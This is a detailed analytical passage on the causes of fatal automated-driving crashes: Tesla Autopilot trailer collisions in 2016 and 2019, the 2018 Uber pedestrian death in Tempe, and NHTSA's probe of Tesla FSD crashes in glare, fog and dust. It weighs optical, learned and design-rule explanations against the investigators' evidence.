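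According to the footnote, the side of a trailer was not a "true" target for the camera's EyeQ3 chip, and the radar was built to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. The car needed both sensors to agree before it braked, so either limit alone would have prevented braking.

"Not a true target" may mean that the dataset contained no side views of trailers, or that it contained them with a label other than "target". Either way, the network had not learned to report the side of a trailer as a vehicle to brake for, which would make the cause a learned one. But the training followed from a decision about what the product was for, so the learned cause is hard to separate from the design-rule cause. The footnote is also an inference from the system's design, since NHTSA's engineers did not have the images from the crash and could not run them through the chip.

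The NTSB explains that, with adaptive cruise control on, emergency braking could also respond to an object in the car's path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, if the radar detected it too. The missing training images therefore cannot explain the crash alone, because the camera could have detected the trailer as an unknown object. The recorded data showed no detection of any vehicle or object around the time of the crash. Neither agency's report gives the camera and radar outputs separately, so nobody outside Tesla can tell whether only one of them detected the trailer.

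### The limits of emergency braking on crossing traffic

The weakness was well known by 2016. In 2007 a consortium of car makers began a project for NHTSA to develop tests for automatic braking. Its final report, published in 2011, validated camera, radar and combined systems for rear-end collisions, but not for collisions in which another vehicle drives straight across the car's path or turns left across it. No system responded reliably in these crossing collisions, whatever its configuration or settings. The project's engineers wrote that the systems usually recognised the target "very late or not at all prior to impact".

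They explained that a crossing vehicle is in the sensors' view for only a short time and that its movements are hard to predict. They added that a car that brakes for every vehicle approaching from the side will also brake for many that are about to stop. According to the report, makers were unlikely to be able to offer the function soon, and other technologies might deal with these crashes better.

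After the Williston crash, NHTSA surveyed car makers and several suppliers to find out whether anything had changed. None of their answers suggested that it had.

NHTSA also tested a 2015 Tesla Model S 85D and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. In the rear-end tests, each car approached a vehicle that was stopped, moving slowly or braking. The agency ran these tests with the driver in control, with adaptive cruise control on, and with both adaptive cruise control and lane centring on. Both cars avoided a collision in most of them. Neither car responded effectively when NHTSA moved a realistic artificial vehicle across its path, either straight across or in a left turn.

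These track tests are the strongest evidence in the Williston case, because they reproduced the failure without the white trailer or the sky. They also reproduced it in a car from another manufacturer. They do not show which part of the system failed, since a missed detection and a rule that ignored the target would have looked the same from outside. They also do not rule out that the Tesla's camera failed to distinguish the trailer from the sky that afternoon. But they make it very hard to argue that a better-lit trailer would have saved the driver.

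NHTSA concluded that braking for crossing traffic was outside the system's expected capabilities and identified no defect. It was judging whether Tesla's product fell short of what the industry offered at the time. The whole industry shared this limit, but that does not affect how the cause is classified.

### Delray Beach, 1 March 2019

Almost three years later, a 2018 Tesla Model 3 drove under a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a crash with nearly the same geometry. The car was travelling south on US Highway 441 at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone with Autopilot engaged. A truck leaving a farm rolled past a stop sign and crossed in front of it at about 11 mph. The car struck the left side of the trailer just behind its midpoint. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed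 the 50-year-old driver. As at Williston, there was no warning and no braking.

The 2019 crash happened in different light, at 6:17 in the morning, 27 minutes before sunrise and four minutes before the start of civil twilight, when there is enough natural light for ordinary outdoor activities. The sky had some light, but there was no street lighting near the intersection. The Tesla had its low-beam headlights on. The trailer had red-and-white reflective tape along its lower edge, and its amber side lights were clearly visible when investigators inspected it later.

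The car in the 2019 crash had eight cameras, three of them facing forward, while the 2016 car had one. Tesla and Mobileye had ended their partnership in 2016, and the newer car used Tesla's own vision software.

Unlike in the 2016 crash, images from the 2019 crash survived. Tesla gave the NTSB about six seconds of video from the forward camera and a series of stills from all eight cameras. The NTSB found that the truck was visible in the forward video as it crossed the highway, and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen it in time to take evasive action. It cautioned that the camera's images don't show exactly what a driver would have seen.

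Again, the truck was an obstacle only briefly. A security camera at the farm recorded another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, and the truck began to cross only afterwards. At 11 mph, the truck's front would have entered the Tesla's lane roughly 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 80 metres away. Full braking from 69 mph takes about 70 metres on dry asphalt.

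Tesla told the investigators that its forward collision warning and emergency braking were not designed to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. In the NTSB's paraphrase of Tesla's account, the vision system "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat", and no object detected by the cameras ever matched one in the radar data. As in 2016, emergency braking required the cameras and radar to detect the same object.

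"Not consistently" suggests that the cameras' software detected the truck in some frames and then lost it. The NTSB's brief includes only Tesla's summary, without the number of frames, the distance or the label. It also leaves out whether the radar received no usable echo from the trailer or received one that the software filtered out. Each of these details would help to separate the causes.

### What the repetition adds

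The 2019 crash happened before dawn, so a bright sky cannot explain it. The sky may still have contributed to the 2016 crash at Williston, since similar crashes can have different causes, but the 2019 crash shows that Autopilot could fail in this way without a bright sky. An optical explanation of both crashes would have to assume that too much light hid one trailer, that too little light hid the other, and that it was a coincidence that both were crossing the road.

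The 2019 car had different hardware and no longer used Mobileye's software, so Mobileye's dataset of rear views can't account for its failure. Tesla may have trained its own network with the same gap, but no published evidence shows what data it used. Both crashes certainly involved a crossing path, a requirement that camera and radar agree, and emergency braking that its maker had not designed for the situation.

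In September 2016 Tesla had also updated Autopilot to rely less on the camera and more on radar. This was a sensible response to Tesla's explanation for Williston, because radar could find a trailer that the camera had lost against the sky. Radar could equally have made up for a camera network that didn't recognise trailers. At Delray Beach, however, the radar and vision data never matched, so whatever the radar contributed was not enough.

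Two crashes are limited evidence. Both came to the NTSB's attention because someone died, and there are no public figures on how often Autopilot slowed for a crossing truck or how often the driver braked first. The low light at Delray Beach may also have made the vision system's detections less steady. Running the surviving video through the original software, first unchanged and then with the scene brightened, could test this, but the NTSB's brief reports no such test.

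According to Tesla's manual, Autopilot was for limited-access highways without cross traffic, but the software let drivers use it on any road with adequate lane markings. The five-mile stretch of highway around the Delray Beach crash had 34 intersecting roads and driveways. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla was the only one of the six that did not officially respond.

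In a separate investigation, Tesla told the NTSB that such limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. In response to a related recommendation, NHTSA said it had no current plans to develop a method for checking whether manufacturers enforced these limits. Restricting the system by road type would probably have prevented both crashes as they happened, but it would not have made either car better at detecting trailers.

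### Probable causes and verdicts

For both the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, the NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. At Williston, the system detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active. At Delray Beach, the driver engaged Autopilot's steering 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the system detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At the car's speed, the system would not have shown its first warning until about 25 seconds had passed.

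The NTSB named a design that let the driver disengage as a contributing cause of both crashes. At Williston, the design had also let the driver use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. For Delray Beach, the NTSB added Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had such safeguards. The NTSB did not explain in either statement of cause why the system failed to detect the truck, so conclusions about perception have to come from the rest of the evidence.

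The evidence best supports a design rule as the cause of the Williston crash, with high confidence. The images are lost, which would normally leave the cause undetermined, but the system had a documented limit that would very probably have prevented braking whatever the camera recorded. The survey, the track tests, Mobileye's statement and Tesla's remarks about the radar all support this explanation. It is not certain because the car could, in principle, brake for an unclassified object.

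There was probably also a learned cause, but this is inferred from the EyeQ3's training data and deserves only moderate confidence. It is not known whether the trailer was also too faint in the image. The sun's position and the slope of the road are evidence against this, and the crash can be explained without it, because better light alone would probably not have made the car brake.

The conclusion that a design rule was a cause is just as well supported for Delray Beach, where Tesla confirmed the limit to investigators. The evidence for a learned cause is stronger than at Williston, because a person can see the truck in the surviving video and Tesla acknowledged that its vision system did not track it consistently. Darkness may have contributed, and if the system would have detected the truck steadily in a brighter scene, its failure was both optical and learned. Nobody outside Tesla can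 settle this without the frame-by-frame output or a replay. Even if the cameras had detected the truck steadily, the car would not have braked without a matching radar detection.

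## The 2018 Uber pedestrian death in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The public learned what the car's software had detected from one moment to the next, which it never did after the two trailer crashes. That record contradicts the first explanation people heard, that darkness had hidden Herzberg.

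### The account that darkness hid her

The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been hard for a human or a computer to avoid because Herzberg "came from the shadows right into the roadway" (Fortune, 2018). Moir was relying on video from the car, and her department had barely started its investigation. A day later she called the crash "unavoidable", according to Phoenix New Times' *Tempe Police Chief Regrets Premature Blabbing About Self-Driving Uber Crash*.

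Police then released a 21.8-second clip from the car. CBS News reported that in the clip, the car's lights don't reach Herzberg until a second or two before the impact. Other details also suggested that she was hard to see. She wore a dark coat and blue jeans, and the bicycle had no reflectors on its wheels. Its other reflectors faced forwards and backwards, so none pointed at the approaching car. Years later, Vasquez's lawyers still described the place as a "darkened section" of the avenue. Kratter and Morrison added in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that the bicycle lacked a front headlight. The NTSB did see a small headlight in the video, apparently switched on, but its beam pointed across the road.

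When the clip came out, two experts who watched it told the Associated Press (2018) that the car's laser and radar sensors should have spotted Herzberg. A dark camera video is weak evidence of what those sensors could detect.

The road was also brighter than the video suggested. Four days after the crash, at the same hour and under the same lighting, police drove the crashed Volvo towards the spot at 5 mph. An officer of about Herzberg's height, in similar dark clothes, stood near the median with a bicycle. The officer at the wheel could see her from 637 feet (194 metres). That officer was driving slowly and expecting a pedestrian, so the distance is a generous estimate for an ordinary driver. But the NTSB's investigators, who attended the test, also judged that the street lamps lit Herzberg's path well enough for the operator to have seen her. Five of the six lamps within about 600 feet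 of the crash site were working when police arrived, and the nearest lamp was 47 feet from the point of impact.

In 2019 prosecutors wanted firmer evidence before deciding whether to charge Vasquez. Police closed part of the street one night to test the lighting with a similar Volvo, as Associated Press' *Police test lighting in probe of Uber self-driving crash* reported. An engineering firm, Wolf Technical Services, analysed the lighting for them. According to Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019), the firm found that the light was two to three times what a driver with normal vision needs to see colour and fine detail, and that Vasquez could have recognised a person crossing from 1,700 feet (about 520 metres), with or without headlights. Wolf also concluded that every lamp had been working, which conflicts with the NTSB's account of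 one of them. The 1,700-foot figure is nearly three times the distance in the police test, but both are far greater than the 350 feet (107 metres) at which the car's radar first detected Herzberg.

Wolf's experts looked for a reason Uber's video was so underexposed and found none. The newspaper had filmed the scene with a GoPro at the same time of night, about a week after the crash, and its video showed more light on the road. Two cameras can expose the same scene differently, so the comparison would be weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the NTSB's observations on site. By June 2018, Tempe's police investigators had contradicted their chief and called the crash "entirely avoidable".

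### What the car recorded

Uber supplied a playback of the sensor data at the NTSB's request, and investigators used it to build a timeline. The table follows the NTSB's final version of that timeline. "Other" is the software's label for an unknown object, and the left lane is the one next to the car's own.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
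| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Radar detects her and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Software treats her as a new object, with no history or speed |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary | Label changes, so she has no history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left lane | Label holds, so software uses her history and assigns a goal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | Each change of label discards her history |
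| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary | Label changes, so she has no history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane | Label holds, but software sees no conflict |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
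| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had been slowing before the impact for a right turn at the next junction, not in reaction to Herzberg. The software had made that plan 3.6 seconds before the impact. Because of a communication delay, it is unclear whether the emergency slowdown began before Vasquez took the wheel.

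The NTSB's first published figures differed slightly from those in its final report, which replaced them. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the preliminary findings, reports that radar and lidar first observed the pedestrian about six seconds before impact and that the system recognized an emergency at 1.3 seconds.

Almost everything in the timeline came from Uber. The NTSB checked the car's speed and movements against data from Volvo's control modules, and the two sources agreed. Volvo's modules did not record what Uber's software detected or how it classified those detections, so no second source confirms the classifications. Kratter and Morrison, who were defending a client with an interest in blaming Uber, accused the Tempe police of handing much of their investigation to the company. The evidence for the classifications does depend on Uber's honesty,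 but Uber seems unlikely to have invented a record that reflects so badly on it.

Radar or lidar detected Herzberg for more than five seconds before the crash, and the system reported no sensor fault during the trip. On this evidence, darkness did not hide her from the car's sensors. The remaining question is why the software did so little with the detections.

### The label that kept changing

The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. The sensors detected her and the software misclassified her, so this part of the failure has a learned cause. The label "bicycle" had some basis, since she was pushing one. Her shape in the lidar data may also have been confusing, because she was walking beside the bicycle and a rider would be above the frame.

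The published evidence does not fully establish that the cause was learned, though. In the factual part of its final report, the NTSB wrote that the system never classified the victim as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, a case its design did not consider. Read literally, this means that even the wrong label came from a design rule. In its analysis, the board wrote that the software could identify pedestrians, and it attributed the failure to the difficulty of identifying objects in general. The board described the labels in detail but did not explain how the classifier arrived at them or whether it took her location into account.

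The system's changing labels for Herzberg favour the learned explanation. She was away from a crosswalk the whole time, so a rule about crosswalks could explain why the system never classified her as a "pedestrian", but not why it switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". That looks like a trained model giving inconsistent labels to an object it had not learned to recognise. Fortune (2019) combined two separate faults, the software's trouble recognising her and its rules for reacting to her, when it reported that the car wasn't programmed to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

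### Losing her history

A car may still avoid an object it has mislabeled if it can predict where the object is going. Uber's software made this prediction harder by discarding an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed.

The table shows this effect between 4.2 and 3.9 seconds. When the software relabelled Herzberg as a vehicle from lidar data, it had no history for her and assumed she was standing still. Three-tenths of a second later the label had not changed, so the software assigned her a vehicle's usual goal and predicted that she would drive along the left lane. Then the label changed again. The same thing happened with "bicycle" at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds. Neither prediction put her in front of the car.

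Her earlier positions would have been enough to correct this. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the left lane, which begins about 20 feet from the kerb, based on the road widths in the NTSB's report. She was therefore crossing at about 6 feet (1.8 metres) per second, a brisk walk. The car's lane began 13.6 feet further on, so at that speed she would have reached it about 1.6 seconds before the impact. In the log, she is partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds.

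This calculation is rough, but it uses only two positions, and the car was still 243 feet (74 metres) away when the pedestrian reached the second. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the car could brake, it would need about 42 metres to stop from that speed.

The software lost the pedestrian's tracking history because of a design rule. Someone at Uber decided that a change of label should erase the history, perhaps because a new label can mean that the sensors have picked up a different object, whose past positions would be misleading. But the rule made the car's prediction depend on the least reliable part of its perception. It did harm only because the label was unstable, so the failure also had a learned cause. If the label had stayed the same or the history had been kept, the software would have had a much better chance of predicting that she would cross.

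The last "other" label, 1.5 seconds before impact, shows how the two faults combined. Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right, but the software treated her as stationary and planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking toward. Three-tenths of a second later, that maneuver was no longer possible.

### Pedestrians away from a crosswalk

The most widely reported defect was a rule that assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The rule was clearly a design flaw, but it contributed less directly to Herzberg's death than the headlines suggested.

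The rule about goals applied to objects the software labelled as pedestrians, and it never gave her that label. If it had consistently labelled her correctly, it might have predicted her crossing from her speed despite this rule. The crosswalk assumption therefore mattered either because it affected the label, as one passage of the NTSB's report suggests, or because it removed a safeguard that would have applied if the label had been right.

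Uber had reason to expect pedestrians there. Its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operator training covered jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. The median next to the crash site had X-shaped brick paving that looked like a footpath, although four signs there prohibited crossing. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch over 24 hours, though a nearby concert probably raised the number.

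### A second without braking

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software had finally placed Herzberg in the car's path. It then began a one-second delay that Uber had built in to guard against false alarms. It did not alert the operator until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The car would have hit the pedestrian even without the one-second delay. Based on the logged speeds, it was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and stopping from 43 mph at Uber's braking cap of 7 metres per second squared takes about 27 metres. If the car had braked at that cap immediately, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph. But Uber also let braking increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, and under that limit the car would have hit her at around 35 mph, only slightly slower than the actual 39.

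Removing the delay alone would thus have changed little, but removing the limits as well could have changed a lot. Tempe police measured that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. In theory, it would have stopped just short of her, though the time real brakes need to reach full force would probably have used up the margin. Uber's design rules therefore made the difference, 1.2 seconds before impact, between a severe collision and a slight one or none. They contributed more to the severity of the collision than to the collision itself, which the earlier faults had already made likely.

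### Volvo's own emergency braking

Volvo sold the XC90 with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists and might have intervened. Uber's test cars switched both off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize one system over the other if both commanded braking.

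After the crash, Volvo simulated how its warning and braking system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations, often because slowing gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

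The simulation assumed that Volvo's sensors worked ideally, so it did not test whether the system's camera could have detected her at night. Volvo's system also handled pedestrians only up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when the brakes would have been applied. Volvo was also assessing its own product. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-research centre, provided a better check by recreating the crash on a closed course, using the same model at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

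Switching off Volvo's system is another design-rule cause, since that system could have perceived the pedestrian and braked. The NTSB found that switching it off without fully replacing it removed a layer of safety. Uber's software was worse than Volvo's in at least one respect, because Volvo's would brake to reduce the force of a collision it could not prevent.

### What the cameras contributed

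An optical explanation is still somewhat plausible only for the cameras. In recordings from both the driving system's forward camera and a separate dashcam, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, when she was about 38 metres away. In the dashcam footage, her white shoes appear first and then the bicycle's wheel rims. Both recordings were much darker than the road looked to investigators, so the poor visibility probably came from the lens, exposure or image processing rather than the darkness.

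The NTSB's timeline attributes every label to radar or lidar and none to a camera. Its analysis says that lidar, radar and camera detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact, which is hard to reconcile with the timeline, where radar alone made the first detection. It is also uncertain whether the recorded video matches the images the software received.

Uber's software combined data from the three kinds of sensor to classify an object. A clear camera image of the woman walking, five seconds before impact, might have led it to settle on the label "pedestrian" and prevented the crash. No published test has checked this, so how much optics contributed to the unstable label is unknown. The lidar log rules out a purely optical cause, and such logs can do the same for later robotaxis that carry lidar.

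### Uber's re-run with newer software

The NTSB asked Uber how the changes it made after the crash would have affected the outcome. Uber ran the crash through a version of its software from September 2018, six months newer than the one in the car. It reported that the newer version would have detected Herzberg and classified her as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. Uber also reported that this version would have predicted her crossing, started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash.

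If the claim is accurate, it is strong evidence against a purely optical cause, because it describes a replay test in which better software succeeded on the original sensor data. But the NTSB described the input in two ways. The *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, describes Uber simulating "the sensor data from the crash". The final report describes Uber simulating the circumstances of the crash, including the surroundings and the pedestrian's known positions. A test on the recorded data would show that the car's sensors had captured enough to recognise her. A test on a reconstructed scene would show much less, because simulated sensor data can be cleaner than real data.

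The published evidence doesn't separate the learned cause from the design rules. By September 2018 Uber had made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and removed the braking delay. The NTSB noted that the new version contained other changes too. Uber reported a correct label, so the perception software had probably improved as well, but nobody has published a run with only the label corrected or only the history preserved. The NTSB's account also doesn't include a control run showing that the old software failed again on the same input.

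Uber also ran the test itself, and the board reported the result as Uber's statement without repeating the test. In six months, engineers could have tuned the software to this crash, deliberately or not. Uber said that its changes had not increased false alarms, but that was at test speeds of up to 25 mph, and the Tempe car was travelling at 44 mph. The timing is plausible, since 88 metres is about twice the distance the car would have needed to brake.

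The evidence supports both learned and design-rule causes. The design rules are more certain, because Uber described them to investigators and then changed them. The learned cause deserves moderate confidence, since the evidence for it is the pattern of labels and what Uber reported about its newer software.

### Probable cause and consequences

The NTSB concluded that Vasquez's distraction by her phone probably caused the crash. She had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Records showed her account streaming a television programme for the whole trip, although she told investigators she had been monitoring the system's tablet.

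An attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, because the car was still coming out of a curve. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and begin responding in time to prevent the crash. That estimate looks cautious, since a car braking fully from 44 mph stops in about 21 metres.

The first contributing factor was Uber's poor safety culture, which showed in its inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective supervision of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing its operators but seldom checked the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. The other factors were Arizona's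 weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing, which the methamphetamine in her blood may help to explain.

The board issued six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated cars on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments continually. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing risk, including inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application before issuing a permit. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and asked Uber to finish building a safety management system. None of the six concerns classification, tracking or braking software, which Uber had already changed.

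Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber.

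## Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) uses only cameras to perceive the road, so if glare or fog hides a vehicle from them, investigators have no other sensor's record of where it was. In the Uber crash, they had a lidar log, which showed that darkness had not hidden Elaine Herzberg from the test car.

NHTSA's FSD investigation is the best field evidence of an optical cause. In March 2026 NHTSA wrote that the camera-based system's performance "degrades significantly" in glare and airborne obscurants such as fog and dust. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system either did not detect that common conditions had impaired its view or warned the driver only just before impact. The NTSB wrote nothing as direct about light after the crashes in Williston, Delray Beach or Tempe.

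NHTSA's investigation began in October 2024 as a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of four crashes and an estimated 2.4 million cars. It later became an engineering analysis, EA26002, of nine crashes and 3.2 million cars. The number of cars grew partly because NHTSA added newer model years. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. Seven of the nine crashes came from Standing General Order reports or the press, and NHTSA lists no owner complaints as a basis for the analysis. The count depends heavily on what Tesla finds and reports, and NHTSA suspects that some crashes are missing.

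### The Rimrock crash and the missing descriptions of the light

The only death among the nine crashes occurred on 28 November 2023 near Rimrock, Arizona, where a Tesla with FSD engaged struck a pedestrian. NHTSA included it in the original four crashes, all of which happened after the car entered an area of reduced visibility. The agency attributed the poor visibility to "conditions such as sun glare, fog, or airborne dust" but did not say which condition applied to which crash. Footage of the Rimrock crash from the Tesla's camera, which Bloomberg published in June 2025, shows strong sun glare.

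A crash report normally includes a narrative, where any description of the sun or fog would appear. The Washington Post sued for Tesla's safety records, and a federal judge found in 2026 that the crash narratives and the hardware and software versions were confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge was not convinced that NHTSA could also withhold data on the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work.

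Tesla has tried to keep the later evidence confidential too. In December 2025, NHTSA requested data on 22 reported incidents, and in March 2026 it requested data on eight. Tesla argued in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) that its answers would reveal how its software works, what data its cars transmit and how it investigates incidents. It repeated the argument in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026).

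NHTSA reported that Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and that in each of them FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". It did not publish how many crashes were of each kind. If FSD never detected the vehicle, the vehicle may have been too faint throughout, or the detector may have missed it in a usable image. Uniform fog does not easily explain why FSD would lose a vehicle it had already detected, because a vehicle gets clearer as the car approaches it. The car must have driven into worse conditions, such as a thicker patch of fog or a bend towards the sun, or the software dropped the vehicle for another reason.

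### How glare and fog remove contrast

Sun glare degrades a camera's image mostly through stray light in the car's own optics. When a low sun is in or just outside the camera's view, some of its light scatters off dust and scratches on the windscreen or reflects between the surfaces of the lens. This stray light spreads over part of the image, adding about the same amount of light to a van as to the road around it. The difference in brightness between them stays the same but becomes a much smaller share of the total.

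Suppose, using invented figures, that the shaded rear of a van has a luminance of 2,000 cd/m² and the road around it has 3,000. With a saturation level of 4,000, the simple camera from the earlier trailer example records the road as 191 and the van as 128, a gap of 64 levels before rounding. If glare adds the equivalent of 30,000 to both, they both clip to 255 at the same exposure, and the van can't be distinguished from the road. If the camera shortens its exposure until saturation comes at 40,000, it records the road as 210 and the van as 204, so the van is distinguishable again, but the gap is a tenth of what it was without glare.

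Fog and dust scatter away part of the light from the van before it reaches the car, and send other light towards the camera in its place, as the fog formula given earlier describes. Unlike lens glare, fog shrinks the difference itself, and does so exponentially with distance. In the earlier example, fog with 100 metres' visibility left 5% of the difference at 100 metres. Fog with 50 metres' visibility leaves only 0.25% at the same distance.

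A car at 65 mph needs about 92 metres to stop on dry asphalt, assuming a one-second reaction time. A camera might detect the van just in time in the thinner fog, but almost certainly would not in the thicker fog, where the only safe response is to slow down before anything appears.

Dust is patchier than fog, so a car can pass from clear air into a dense cloud within a second or two, with little time to notice the change. A low sun makes both worse because small particles scatter most of the light in roughly its original direction. A camera facing the sun through haze therefore records a much brighter veil of scattered light than one with the sun behind it.

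### What photon counting can and cannot recover

According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a "breakthrough" feature it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. NHTSA had no information on when Tesla had deployed the feature or in which cars, and in July 2026 the agency was still asking for a technical description.

Every camera sensor measures photons in some way, so the phrase probably means that Tesla's network receives values close to the sensor's own counts, without most of the processing that makes a picture look good to a person. That processing can remove useful detail in glare. Software often squeezes the brightest part of the range to fit a bright scene into 256 levels, which could shrink the six-level gap in the example to one or two. Noise reduction and video compression may then remove the gap altogether.

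The raw counts would preserve more information. Suppose each pixel in the example can hold 10,000 electrons. With the shortened exposure, the road produces 8,250 and the van 8,000, a gap of 250. Light arrives randomly, so a count of 8,250 varies by about its square root, or 91 electrons, from one pixel to the next. The gap is less than three times this noise, which makes it hard to see in a single pixel. Averaging over 100 pixels reduces the noise to about nine electrons, so the van stands out. A network that receives these counts could learn to detect the van.

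Photon counting can't restore a pixel that has already filled up. At the original exposure, the van and the road would both reach 10,000 electrons, so the counts, like the finished picture, would show no difference between them. Photon counting also can't remove the randomness that glare adds. Without the glare, the van and road would have differed by 2,500 electrons, with similar noise, and a single pixel would have been enough to tell them apart.

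A better way of reading the sensor helps less in fog. With the exposure set for the darker scene, the van at 100 metres in the thinner fog differs from its surroundings by about 125 electrons, which careful averaging could still detect. In the thicker fog the difference is about six electrons, barely larger than the noise that remains after averaging over 400 pixels, roughly the size of a van at that distance. The better method would let the camera see some metres farther, but the additional fog would soon cancel the gain.

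Dirt on the windscreen also limits photon counting, which only measures the light that gets through. Electrek, a trade site critical of Tesla, reports in *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* that condensation can form between a camera's lens and its outer cover, and that the system sometimes doesn't detect it. Electrek gives no figures on how often this happens, and NHTSA has not linked it to any of the nine crashes.

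### The warning that came too late

Poor visibility might excuse a missed detection, but the car's software should also have detected the poor visibility itself. When Tesla moved to cameras alone in mid-2021, it built a system to detect degraded visibility and sent it to existing and new cars by software update. The system uses the camera images and can alert the driver or hand back control.

Light and weather are a weak excuse for failing to detect poor camera visibility, because a van can be completely invisible in an image that is still obviously degraded. A washed-out frame contains large areas of nearly equal brightness, and fog reduces the contrast of distant objects before near ones. These signs are often easier to detect than the van. Detection is harder when the degradation is partial, such as a patch of glare covering only the lane ahead or haze that thickens gradually.

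NHTSA asked Tesla for the classification thresholds and the training, validation and test data of two versions of this function, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", so it is evidently treating them as trained classifiers. A classifier could fail from a learned cause, such as too few examples of dust in its training data. If it instead outputs a high probability of fog that falls just short of a threshold chosen by an engineer, the cause is a design rule.

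The threshold for warning drivers of a poor view is hard to set because poor views are rare. In an invented example, the view is dangerously degraded in 100 of 100,000 minutes of driving. A classifier that catches 90 of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others would produce about 1,000 false alarms, or 11 for each correct one, and drivers would soon learn to ignore it. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 100 but catch only 60 of the bad minutes. Drivers would trust those warnings more, but they would get none in the other 40 dangerous minutes. Tesla has not published its own numbers.

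A correct alarm can also come too late. At 65 mph the car covers 29 metres every second, so a driver who needs 92 metres to stop must receive the warning at least 3.2 seconds before the impact. This assumes the driver reacts within a second, which is optimistic for someone who has been watching a car drive itself. NHTSA wrote that the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene. Drivers can't easily judge how much the fog they see through the windscreen affects the cameras.

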